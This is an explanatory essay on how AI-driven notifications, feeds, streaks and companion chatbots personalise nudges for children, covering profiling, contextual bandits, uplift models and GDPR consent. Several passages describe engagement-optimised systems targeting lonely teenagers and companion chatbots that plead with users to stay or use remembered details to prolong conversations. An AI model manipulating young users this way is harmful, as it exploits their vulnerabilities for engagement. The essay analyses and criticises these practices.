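# Personalised Nudging of Children and Teenagers by AI: Profiling, Behavioural Design and the Limits of Consent

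## What a personalised nudge is

Online services steer their users through small design choices, such as which video comes next, which button is largest and when the phone buzzes. A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably influences what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing its cost. With a personalised nudge, the service uses data about one person to choose a nudge for them, and changes it as they respond. Regulators, companies and philosophers disagree about whether services should do this to people under 18, and on what terms.

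Suppose two 14-year-olds in the same class have Instagram. The girl tends to open alerts about her friends' stories on the bus home, so her phone buzzes at ten past four with a story from a close friend. The boy ignores those alerts but watches football clips after dinner, so his phone stays quiet until eight, when he gets an alert for a clip from an account he has never followed. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes models that determine who gets a notification, when, and with what content. Meta trains them to increase clicks and other measures such as time spent. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, a public description from December 2024, adds that most notifications go out immediately, but that for less urgent ones the system looks for the best time to reach each user. Both pupils keep all their options, because they can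 swipe the alert away or turn off that type of alert in the settings.

### From nudge to hypernudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They defined it as any aspect of "choice architecture", the setting in which someone decides, that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake. *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) counts reminders, warnings, GPS directions and defaults (settings that apply unless someone changes them) as nudges, but excludes taxes, subsidies and fines. An Instagram alert meets this definition because it is a kind of reminder and the user can dismiss it with one swipe.

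The definition of a nudge doesn't require it to benefit the person, although the best-known examples concern pensions and healthy food, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes nudges as a way to get people to make better choices. Sunstein accepts that private firms nudge too, and that they sometimes profit from exploiting people's biases. Meta trains its notification models for engagement, which can increase whether or not the girl is better off for opening the app at ten past four.

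In *'Hypernudge'* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that large-scale data has changed what a nudge can do. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps, neither of which compels the driver to do anything. The hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances, while Google Maps gives each driver a different instruction. If the driver ignores it, Google Maps works out another from the car's new position and the traffic ahead.

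On Yeung's account, the service adjusts what a person sees as that person's data profile grows. It also stores people's responses, which it can reuse for other purposes, and adjusts the choices it offers everyone in light of trends across all its users. If the girl ignores a suggested clip, her next alert may change, and the record of her ignoring it may help shape what her classmate gets. One such system can act on millions of people at once, which is part of why Yeung finds it much more troubling than a speed hump.

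She calls hypernudges "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". Whether they are potent is an empirical question, but she argues from how the technology works rather than from experiments that measure its effects.

In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) complains that writers used Yeung's word loosely, some of them for almost any digital influence on behaviour. He examines the supposed features of a hypernudge to see which are new, and argues that personalisation is not. His example is a project that texted American high-school students about their applications for student aid. Students who had not begun were told to start, those who were halfway through were told to finish, and those who had finished were reminded about supporting documents. This took only a short script that read the status of each application, and Mills does not think it deserves a new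 word. Hiddenness is not much better for telling hypernudges from ordinary nudges, since critics had long accused ordinary nudges of being hidden too.

The remaining difference is the speed and breadth of the feedback. The texts went out periodically and responded to one fact about each student, while Google Maps responds continuously, and to other drivers as well. Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". On this view, each alert on the girl's phone is still an ordinary nudge, and the hypernudge is the system that sends another alert when she ignores the last one. Google Maps similarly gives drivers directions for turning round as soon as they miss a turn, whereas a speed hump has no further effect once they have crossed it.

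Mills thinks such systems impose burdens that single nudges mostly do not, because refusing takes repeated effort and it is hard to work out why a given prompt has appeared. The operator also has to experiment on people to learn what works. For example, Meta (2022) described a trial on Instagram in which it randomly withheld half of the eligible notifications to measure their effect.

This creates a problem for the original definition, which requires a nudge to be easy to avoid. Each alert is easy to avoid, but avoiding all of them may take considerable effort. Mills quotes the philosopher Marjolein Lanzing's view that people cannot opt out of hypernudges without quitting the service. That claim is too strong for notifications, because Instagram lets users switch off whole categories. It is closer to the truth for the order of a feed, at least where a service offers no unpersonalised version.

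*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) uses the term "AI-nudging" instead, and adds that a learning system meant to increase engagement may arrive at a nudge no designer planned, by adapting to what users do. A cafeteria manager decides to move the fruit, but nobody at Meta need have decided that the boy should get football at eight. "Personalised nudge" covers the whole range from the student-aid texts, at the slow end, to a feed that reorders itself after every swipe.

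### Persuasion, dark patterns and manipulation

Arguments about children's apps often fail to distinguish nudging from similar forms of influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, reserve "persuasion" for open appeals to someone's capacity to deliberate, through arguments or incentives that the person can resist. A game company persuades when it tells a 13-year-old that a second login step will keep thieves out of the account and leaves the choice to the player. If it turns the second step on by default, it nudges the player towards the same end without having to give a reason.

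A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2022 that Epic Games had laid out the buttons in Fortnite, a game popular with children, so confusingly that players bought items with one accidental press, for instance while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. Such a design does not require a profile, because the same layout can confuse any player. Personalised nudges are not necessarily deceptive, but a company can personalise a dark pattern, for example by timing a confusing offer for the moment when a particular player is most likely to make a mistake.

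Manipulation is harder to define. Susser and colleagues describe it as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions towards someone else's ends. They discuss a 2017 Australian newspaper report about a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, Facebook could work out when people as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or a "failure", and advertisers could use those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said that the analysis helped marketers understand how people express themselves and was not a tool for targeting ads. Susser and colleagues note that the company did not deny that the insights could be used for targeting. This is at most evidence of a capability, but it gives a fair idea of what manipulation would look like in practice. For example, a girl might be shown an advert for a diet plan because she had just posted as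 if she felt worthless, without being told why she was seeing it.

By that standard, only some nudges manipulate. Sunstein goes further and says that most nudges are entirely open, since a label or reminder that nobody notices will not work. He also cites experiments in which default rules kept their effect after people learned about them. Most of his examples, however, are traditional nudges, which are the same for everyone. As of 2022, Mills knew of no study that had tested whether a hypernudge still works once people can see how it operates. The girl on the bus can see her alert, but not the prediction behind its content and timing.

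Hiddenness may also be the wrong test for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery and others as pressure that stops short of coercion, and they have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. This matters for teenagers because some of the influence in their apps is in plain sight. A rule against only covert influence would not cover a counter that resets if a user skips a day, or a companion chatbot (a conversational AI system that people use as a friend or partner) that answers a goodbye with a plea to stay.

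PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports that the European Commission issued guidance in February 2025 on which kinds of influence the AI Act permits and forbids.

### Profiling, consent and the rights of children

Personalised nudging depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer or predict someone's traits, interests, state or behaviour. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines profiling similarly. A profile need not contain anything intimate, since a count of the football alerts the boy has opened is enough to predict whether he will open another.

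Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For the girl, "freely given" means that she has a genuine choice and can refuse without suffering for it. Because consent must be specific, her agreement to one use of her data does not cover another. She must know who will use the data and for what. She must also actively signal agreement, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Where an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for children under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing data, and a company that can rely on another ground does not need consent.

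Yeung also argues that even valid consent to the use of data is not consent to covert steering. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that it puts healthier dishes where customers are more likely to choose them. A customer who reads the sign and walks in has accepted the nudge, but someone who accepts a broad privacy policy has not. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread between users, and claimed that they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that no user could reasonably have expected such an experiment.

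Nudging children also raises the question of who should decide. The debate draws on two principles from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which binds states rather than companies and which the United States has never ratified. The first is that the child's best interests must be a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. The second is that parents should guide children in line with their "evolving capacities", so that young people gain more say over their lives as they mature. These principles rarely conflict for a six-year-old, but they can for a 16-year-old, since a rule that turns off her personalised feed may spare her some late nights but also stops her from making that choice herself.

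Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone* (2021), treat children as agents who are still becoming autonomous. People's choices grow out of desires and values that they began to form early in life. A child who stops eating meat after visiting a slaughterhouse may still avoid it at forty because of that visit. Adults therefore have a reason to protect this formative stage, since interfering with it can undermine decisions made much later. But Smith and de Villiers-Botha also accept that overriding a child's choices becomes harder to justify as the child's abilities grow.

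Those abilities develop at different times. Many children can tell an advert from a programme before they understand that a toy company may be paying their favourite video maker. Concern about what friends think tends to grow in early adolescence, while self-control keeps developing into adulthood. A 15-year-old may therefore recognise a sponsored post as advertising and still find it very hard to leave a group chat at midnight. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* asserts that adults can often overcome a nudge if they wish to, but that children and adolescents hardly ever can. This is a sweeping claim about an age range that runs from nursery school to near adulthood.

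There are three broad views on what to do. The first is that a service may nudge young users as long as it tells families plainly how it does so and lets them refuse. The second, which the audit framework represents, is that a service may go ahead if it passes an independent check of the risks to children and of what the company has done about them. Smith and de Villiers-Botha hold the strictest view, that services should not use personalised nudges on children unless the benefit to the child is clear and significant, as when a prompt encourages a depressed child to talk to their parents.

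## How a profile is turned into a nudge

Personalised nudging runs in a loop. A service collects data about a person, infers traits and temporary states from it, predicts how the person would respond to each prompt it could send, sends one, records the reaction and updates its predictions. In the case of the girl on the bus, Instagram's models had predicted how likely she was to open the alert before her phone buzzed, and her tap became data for later predictions.

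Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, describe how software turns user profiles into nudges in a delivery app. The study is about shopping rather than children, and all three authors work for Aampe, which makes the software. For each user, the software reads data on demographics, past interactions and use of the app. It then builds a message from pieces that marketers have written, such as greetings, offers and tones of voice. It also picks the hour, the day, how often to write, and whether to use a push alert, an email or a text. No person decides what a particular customer gets or when. If the user then opens the app or buys something, the software records a reward, which changes what it sends next. The marketers stopped contributing for the last seven months of an 11-month trial. The software still got more people to open the app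 than the company's ordinary messages did, though its lead was shrinking by the end.

### What the service collects and infers

*A Look Behind the Screens* (FTC, 2024) describes the data that nine social media and video companies fed into their models. The companies were answering orders from December 2020, so the details are several years old. They used what people viewed, searched for, liked, shared and commented on, how long they watched, which accounts they followed, their location and their device. They also used the behaviour of friends and of people with similar habits, and in some cases users' messages and conversations. Several companies acknowledged that past activity was often the most important input. Others did not identify their most important inputs, or said they couldn't.

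*HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, chooses its notifications. For each video in a user's history, its model uses the author, the topic and how long the user watched. If a girl lets a dieting video run for forty seconds, those forty seconds go into her history even if she never touches the screen. The model also uses which notifications she has clicked and which ones Kuaishou has already sent her. When there is too little data on her activity, her age and gender serve as a "stabilizer", so a newcomer's first notifications should depend more on what people like her tend to open.

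Companies also infer facts that users never gave them. The FTC lists age, gender, language, education, relationship status and household income among these, and at least one service for children inferred its users' gender, age, country and region. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out that some companies could detect that a user was 13 or 14 but never that a user was under 13, because they only inferred ages of 13 and over. Under American law, a company that knows a user is under 13 must notify the child's parents and get their consent.

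The same inference can protect young users. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate whether an account belongs to a minor from the general topics of conversation, the times of day it is used and the age of the account. If it estimates that the user is a minor, it turns on extra safeguards and shows no adverts. A service that wants to stop nudging minors may therefore have to do some profiling of all its users to identify them.

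A modern recommender system (software that selects and orders what each user sees) usually stores much of a person's profile as a long list of numbers computed from their history. People who behave similarly get similar lists. Nobody can read "likes football" off the list, but a model can use it to predict who will open a football clip. *Learning Universal User Representations Leveraging Cross-domain User Intent at Snapchat* (2025) describes one such list for each user, which Snapchat reuses across products, including long videos and the camera effects it calls lenses. What a teenager does in one part of the app can therefore change what they are shown in another.

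Mood is harder to document, because the traits in the FTC's list are mostly demographic and the leaked Facebook document about "stressed" teenagers is evidence of a capability at most. But a service can respond to a mood without identifying it. Suppose a boy opens an app at one in the morning, scrolls slowly and messages nobody. If people who behave like that tend to open a certain kind of alert, the model will predict that he is more likely to open it too, even though its data contains no measure of loneliness.

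### How the service picks a prompt

Many of these systems use a contextual bandit, a method named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. "Contextual" means that the best machine may differ from person to person.

Write *x* for what the service knows about a person at a given moment, *a* for a prompt it could send, and *Y* for the result it counts, such as 1 if the person opens the alert and 0 if not. The expected result, E[Y | x, a], is the average of *Y* when people with data *x* receive prompt *a*. The basic rule is to send the prompt with the highest expected result:

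chosen prompt = the *a* that makes E[Y | x, a] largest

A service that always followed this rule would never find out whether it was wrong about the other prompts, so services sometimes try the others. The simplest way is to pick a prompt at random for, say, one alert in ten. Jeunen and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for each prompt, draws one value from each range and sends the prompt with the highest draw. A prompt with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As results come in, the range narrows and the service stops sending a poor prompt.

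The prediction has to allow for people differing in which prompt suits them, not only in how responsive they are. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), which applies a contextual bandit to messages that encourage exercise, gives a formula that adds one term for the person's situation to one term for the type of message. In that formula, tiredness may lower a person's score, but it does so by the same amount for every type of message, so the best type is the same for a tired person as for a rested one. To match messages to people, a model also needs terms for combinations of message and situation, such as "this message, for someone who opens the app late at night".

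### An invented example with three messages

The following numbers are invented. A social app has 3,000 teenage users in three equal groups. The first group checks the app between lessons to see what friends are doing. The second mostly watches football, and the third comes online late in the evening and rarely gets messages. The app can send three notifications. "Your friends are chatting now" appeals to the fear of missing out, "Tonight's best goals" to an interest in football, and "Quiet evening? See who's still up" to loneliness. The table gives the share of each group that opens each notification.

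| Group | "Your friends are chatting now" | "Tonight's best goals" | "Quiet evening? See who's still up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between lessons | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Football | 5% | 12% | 4% |
| Late evening | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| All users | 7% | 7% | 7% |

If the app sends everyone the same notification, 7% open it, whichever one it picks, because (12 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 7. That makes 210 opens. If the app sends each group its favourite instead, 12% open it, which makes 360 opens, 150 more with no new messages.

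The app can learn the figures in the table by first sending the three notifications at random. After 100 sends of each to the late-evening group, "Quiet evening?" should have about 12 opens and the others four or five each. Chance could still put the wrong notification ahead at this stage, but more sends would correct that. If the app then keeps choosing one notification in ten at random, the overall open rate is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 7% = 11.5%, half a percentage point lower than if it always sent "Quiet evening?"

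The software sent "Quiet evening?" to the teenagers most likely to open it, who happened to be the ones with nobody to talk to, just as it sent news of goals to football fans. Nobody at this company decided to exploit lonely teenagers. An engineer asked for more opens, and whoever wrote the line may have meant it kindly. The audit framework for AI-nudging gives a similar example, in which a girl's interests lead a recommender system to push her towards influencers with a stereotyped view of femininity, and she may then take what she sees to be the norm.

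The example favours personalisation because the groups' tastes differ so much. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation. Each of five groups responded to its own best message 40% of the time and to the others 15% of the time, and matching messages to groups doubled the response rate. The researchers then simulated people who all had the same tastes. The contextual bandit still beat random messages by 11.6%, but only because it avoided the weak ones, and sending everyone the best message would have worked just as well. They warn that companies can easily mistake this for a gain from personalisation.

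Lee and colleagues also followed a live test of five push messages on a large marketplace. The test had no measurable effect on the business overall, which they attribute to the messages performing about equally well in the part of the audience that produced most of the conversions. A profile can't improve the choice of message if everyone responds to the messages in the same way. In the one segment where some messages worked better than others, matching messages to users beat random choice by 43%, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

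### Counting only what the prompt changed

Someone who opens an alert might have opened the app anyway. To allow for this, a service can estimate uplift, the difference that the prompt itself makes:

uplift = E[Y | x, a] − E[Y | x, no prompt]

*Y* now has to be something that can happen without an alert, such as using the app that evening. Suppose that 70% of the between-lessons group would use it without an alert and 72% would with their favourite alert, while in the late-evening group the figures are 20% and 29%. Both groups open their favourite alert 12% of the time, so a model that predicts opens would score them the same. The uplift, however, is two percentage points for the between-lessons group and nine for the late-evening group. If the app can send only 1,000 alerts, it would increase use most by sending them all to the late-evening group.

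Uplift is hard to measure because, as *Robust Uplift Modeling with Large-Scale Contexts for Real-time Marketing* (2025) explains, the service sees only one of the two possible outcomes for any person, either with the alert or without it. Comparing people who got alerts with people who didn't doesn't solve this if the service had been sending alerts to its keenest users. This is why Meta withheld Instagram notifications at random in a trial it described in 2022. Because chance decided who got the daily digest of stories, the two groups were otherwise alike, and a model could learn what difference the digest made for different kinds of user.

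Switching to an uplift model changed who received Instagram's digests. Meta's older model predicted clicks, so many digests went to people who already used the app a lot and would have seen the stories anyway. The uplift model cut many of these, and Instagram sent far fewer digests with no fall in engagement. Heavy users got fewer interruptions, but the method also targets the people whose behaviour prompts change most. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a wider industry move from fixed rules and plain prediction to uplift models and bandits.

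People who have stopped using an app regularly are a natural target for notifications. *UniPinRec* (2026) reports that a better model for choosing notification content at Pinterest raised opens by 0.91% among all users and by 1.72% among those who had stopped visiting. These percentages are relative to the old rate and don't measure uplift in the strict sense. Still, such a system may score a teenager who has managed to cut down on an app as a promising target.

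### Feeds, alerts, streaks and offers

In a feed, the service chooses which prompt to show in each position on the screen. The companies in the FTC's report described models that predict how likely a user is to engage with each item and then rank the items. A teenager who watches 100 short clips in an evening gives the service 100 reactions, compared with only three from three notifications. One service in the report used no such models and showed posts in chronological order. According to its internal documents, it therefore had no endless scrolling or viral content.

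Snapchat's engineers judged a new feed system partly by how much time users spent. *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) reports 0.37% more viewing time, 0.09% more time spent and 0.18% more "deep sessions", which the engineers took as a sign of sustained interest and return visits. The gains in time are tiny for each person but add up to many hours across all of Snapchat's users.

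A service has more to decide when it sends a notification. In the survey *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, Agrawal (2026) separates four choices: whom to notify, when, about what and in which words. Agrawal argues that companies have worked hard on the first three and neglected the wording. With a template, a company can send "Order your favourite pizza now", whereas with a language model it can mention the rain, the user's usual restaurant and a new dish on the menu there.

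Repetition causes trouble for any system that favours past successes. If the girl opens stories from one friend, the model will keep sending her that friend, until she finds the alerts annoying and turns them off. Meta deals with this on Instagram by multiplying each alert's predicted value by a penalty for similarity to recent ones:

final score = R × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Here *R* is the original score. Each *p* is 1 if the alert is too similar to a recent one in a given respect, such as author or type, and 0 if not, and each *w* sets how much that similarity lowers the score. In an invented example, a story from the close friend scores 0.12, and the weights are 0.5 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a repeated type. If both apply, the score falls to 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.048, and a fresh football clip scoring 0.05 ranks above it. Meta says that the change cut the number of notifications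 and raised the share that people clicked. It gave users some relief, but it did so through a more refined way of pursuing engagement.

Kuaishou has automated the writing as well. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes several notifications for the same video in styles that engineers chose, including suspense, emotion and practical advice. A separate model then picks the one with the most predicted clicks. To train that model, Kuaishou sent competing versions to small groups of users and recorded which did better. Where the system's notifications replaced the existing ones, clicks rose by 14%. After the writing model was trained on successful past notifications, the suspense version was picked for 12% of videos, up from 6%, and the emotional version for 11%, also up from 6%.

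The picking model in *PushGen* compares only the texts, so it finds the wording that works best on the audience as a whole. Other systems come closer to personal wording. *PushDualGen* (2026), also from Kuaishou, describes a single model that picks a video for each user and can write the accompanying text, in a service that reaches nearly a billion people. Agrawal cites an online shop whose system chose whether to appeal to urgency, value, social proof or novelty based on the type of customer and what had worked on them before. The gains came mostly from customers who had ignored standard messages. In the three-message example, a person had to write "Quiet evening?", but with a language model the app could generate thousands of such lines and keep the ones that users open.

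A streak, which counts the days in a row that someone has used an app, works the same way for every user, but the service can personalise the reminder. Agrawal lists the language-learning app Duolingo among companies that use a contextual bandit for notifications, and an app with streaks could include the streak's length in the context it gives such a system. For example, a girl with a 60-day streak might not have opened the app by nine in the evening. A reminder that she is about to lose her streak may work far better on her than on a boy with a two-day streak, who might respond to a joke instead. If so, the software would learn to send that reminder to users with long streaks.

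Games can run the loop with offers. The data might include where a player keeps failing, what they have bought and how long they have been away, and the software might choose a bundle, its price and when to show it. If players tend to buy extra lives after a fifth defeat in a row, the software will learn to make the offer then, even if nobody has thought about frustration. Uplift matters here because a discount loses money on a player who would have paid the full price. *Estimating the Effect of Timing on Coupon Effectiveness* (2026) applies this reasoning to shopping and estimates how a coupon's effect depends on when the customer registered. The same kind of model could time offers in a game. At least one of the FTC's nine companies used a model to find and target the users most likely to buy a subscription.

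### Chatbots that remember

A companion chatbot gets information about its users from what they write, which may be far more revealing than what they tap on. It needs a memory to use this information in later conversations. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a design in which each user's profile starts as a blank form with headings, which a language model fills in and revises as the user talks. The system also stores short summaries of past conversations, with tags and dates, and retrieves those relevant to a new message. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, describes another system that records facts about the user and the state of the user's relationship with the chatbot.

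Such a memory is a profile, even if the product gives it a friendlier name. Unlike Snapchat's list of numbers, it is something a person can read. A parent or regulator who opened it might find "has fallen out with her best friend" or "worries about her weight", but they still would not know why the chatbot brought up the friend on a particular night.

A chatbot's memory becomes part of a feedback loop when the company scores replies by what the user does next and adjusts the chatbot accordingly. Without that scoring, a chatbot that remembers a maths exam and asks how it went is still using a profile, but it may be designed only to reply sensibly. For example, a 14-year-old might tell her chatbot about a quarrel with a friend and later type goodnight. The chatbot could wish her a good sleep or ask whether the friend ever wrote back. If the company counts further messages as success, the question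 will probably score higher, and a chatbot that remembers more can ask questions she is more likely to answer.

Research systems have shown only modest effects so far. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined a companion called Lita that could start conversations, sometimes because of something in its memory. Lita generated 19,734 possible messages from memories, but a filter let through only 123, and users answered 22 of those within an hour. Across all types of unprompted message, users answered 22% within an hour, compared with 73% of Lita's ordinary replies. This comparison favours ordinary replies, because they reach people who have just written and are already using their phones. Lita's memory was also unreliable, and it lost the largest share of its records for the users who talked most.

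*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used a companion agent called PAIR for 14 days. Over that time, they didn't use it more often, wrote less each day and rated its replies as slightly more helpful. The study links their engagement to growing familiarity with how PAIR responds. PAIR's memory of earlier sessions mainly made it feel more personal. The study doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a chatbot using data on which memories bring teenagers back.

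### How the objective changes the result

The objective, *Y* in the formulas, is the result that the service counts as success. Changing *Y* can change the nudge, even with the same users, messages and software. The next table, also invented, shows the results per 1,000 alerts for the late-evening group. The last column is the number of users who said in a survey the next day that they were glad to have had the alert, minus the number who said they were sorry.

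| Alert | Opens | Minutes in the app | Purchases | Glad minus sorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quiet evening? See who's still up" | 120 | 2,400 | 1 | −20 |
| "Tonight's best goals" | 50 | 300 | 0 | +30 |
| "Your friends are chatting now" | 40 | 400 | 6 | +10 |
| No alert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts opens or minutes will send "Quiet evening?" to this group. If it counts purchases, it will send the alert about friends, perhaps because some users buy virtual gifts for them, and if it uses the survey, it will send the alert about goals. The survey is the only one of these measures on which sending an alert can score worse than sending none. If "Quiet evening?" were the only alert available, a company that used the survey would send nothing, while one that counted opens would send it every night unless it also penalised alerts for annoying people.

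Real systems show the same gaps between measures. In the delivery-app trial, while marketers were still active, the software raised the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification by 65%, but raised the number of days on which they bought something by only 0.3%. Anyone who looked only at opens would have greatly overestimated the software's effect on purchases.

An easy measure can even be misleading. The marketplace that Lee and colleagues studied wanted to increase conversions within 30 days, but it trained its software on a signal from the same day. Users who gave that signal were more likely to convert, but the messages that drew it most often tended to be the worst at producing conversions. The software was therefore being trained to favour the wrong messages. With only five messages, this is a warning sign rather than proof, but Lee and colleagues reproduced the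 effect in simulations and on public data.

Kuaishou's engineers know that clicks are a poor measure of what people value. Liang and colleagues write that clicks mainly show initial interest, and they use feedback from users to steer their model towards better content. They still present their main result as a 0.181% rise in daily users. Bie and colleagues noticed that the names of pop idols and specific numbers attract clicks. They did not train the writing model directly on predicted clicks, because it might have learned to add such details even when they weren't in the video.

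Companies could use the same method to train on wellbeing instead, much as the exercise study uses a bandit to get people moving. But wellbeing is slow and expensive to measure. A click arrives within seconds, while a survey reaches only some users, and effects on sleep or mood may take weeks to appear. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, software that received the result of only one message in ten learned much more slowly than software that received every result. When results took 14 days to arrive, the software had not settled on a good policy after 60 days. Even a company with good intentions therefore has a practical reason to train on clicks or minutes of use.

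Most of these companies also have a commercial reason. The nine in the FTC's report made most of their social media and video revenue from advertising, and most acknowledged using these models to increase engagement, which raises revenue. *Addictive online design* (2026), by the European Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre, also attributes such design to a business model that rewards it. Regulators have begun to object to the product as a whole. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke EU law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

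Changing the service's objective to protect users' wellbeing would not shrink their profiles. To learn which alerts make a 14-year-old feel worse, the service would have to ask her how she feels or infer it, and store the answer with the rest of her data.

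## The case for informing families and letting them choose

A service may need more data about a 14-year-old in order to stop making her feel worse. On the first of the three views, the girl and her parents should decide whether the benefit justifies collecting the data, so the service must inform them and give them settings that work.

### Why families should decide

Ambrose (2026) makes this case about chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Families disagree about how much technology is good for children, and children of the same age differ in what harms them. A parent knows how mature the child is, how closely an adult is watching and what the child wants the chatbot for, while a legislator has to write one rule for everybody.

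Ambrose accepts that some rewards exploit children, for instance when a companion chatbot acts "sad" because its user has missed a day. But an educational companion may also celebrate an A in a test. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits points and rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals to keep users engaged. Ambrose would rather require platforms to give parents controls to restrict such features. A streak might get one 13-year-old to practise Spanish every evening and keep another awake worrying about losing it. A ban on streaks would protect the second child but take away the first one's motivation to practise, whereas parental controls would let each family choose what suits its own child.

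Teenagers also need practice at managing personalised feeds. A 17-year-old who has never had one will get one on her eighteenth birthday, with no experience of managing it. If she had turned one on at 15, found that it kept her up and turned it off again, she would have gained experience that a default setting cannot provide.

Personalisation is often useful. When the FTC proposed limits on prompts to children, objectors pointed to reminders about homework, meditation and language lessons, and to alerts telling children it is their turn in an online game. Ambrose adds that many Facebook and Instagram users preferred the personalised feed when Meta offered a chronological one in 2023. That preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can keep choosing a feed they wish they used less.

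Ambrose has little faith in notices by themselves. Most users ignore warning labels, children often don't understand them, and Ambrose expects them to end up like cookie banners, which people click away unread. This version of the view therefore depends on giving parents time limits, privacy settings, content filters and ways to restrict rewards and flattery. Parents could also set a "child flag" once on each device to signal to apps that the user is underage. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. But the flag is optional, so a child whose parents never set it would get the same service as an adult, unless the company protected minors in some other way.

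A bill in the US Senate deals differently with parents who do nothing. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 and is not law, would require parental consent before any minor could open a chatbot account. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), teenagers could have family accounts in which parents would adjust the safeguards. A teenager's account not linked to a parent would stay at the most protective settings. A parent's involvement would therefore loosen the rules, whereas with the child flag it tightens them.

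Ambrose likes the bill's emphasis on parents but objects to its collection of children's conversation logs. Some teenagers ask chatbots about their sexuality or health because they feel unsafe raising these subjects at home, and not every parent has the child's interests at heart. Letting families choose therefore doesn't settle whether the parent or the child decides. A parent who can read every conversation is better informed, but a 16-year-old who knows this may stop asking the chatbot about sensitive subjects.

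The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, an advocacy paper from July 2026, also starts from differences between parents. Some want tight control, and others want to hear only if their child talks about self-harm. The paper argues that companies have not voluntarily given parents the tools for either. Its example is a Texas family who had banned social media at home and set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+. The App Store rated the companion app Character.AI 12+, so their autistic son could download it at 15. His mother later sued the company behind the app. The parents had done about as much as this view could ask of them, but their control still depended on a rating they did not set. One case cannot show whether notices and controls work in general, but this one shows why many supporters of parental choice want laws to back it.

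### Consent and information under the GDPR

Article 8 of the GDPR sets the minimum age for consent at 16, but member states can lower it to as little as 13. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, uses 13. The girl on the bus could agree by herself in London, but would need a parent's consent in any EU country that has kept the age at 16.

The GDPR requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to check that whoever consents for a younger child has parental responsibility, but it does not define the phrase. Faisal (2025), in *Reforming Child Consent Under the GDPR*, explains that regulators expect the effort to match the risk. A drawing app that stores only a nickname might just need an email from a parent, while a social network that profiles its users would need something harder to fake. Faisal worries that this flexibility lets platforms do the minimum. He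 also objects to the single age cut-off because it treats a 12-year-old, who could reasonably take part in the decision, like a toddler.

Article 8 does not apply to a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. Such a company has to weigh those interests against the child's interests and rights but does not have to ask a parent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises in *Using children's information*, a guide updated in May 2026, that grounds other than consent may protect children better, for example through clearer safeguards. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to judge the risk itself, whereas much of that work falls to the family when a parent clicks "agree".

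Whichever legal ground it uses, the company must explain what it does with the data in language that children can follow. If a parent consents for a child, the parent is the one who needs to understand the request, but the ICO's *How does the right to be informed apply to children?* states that the child keeps their own rights.

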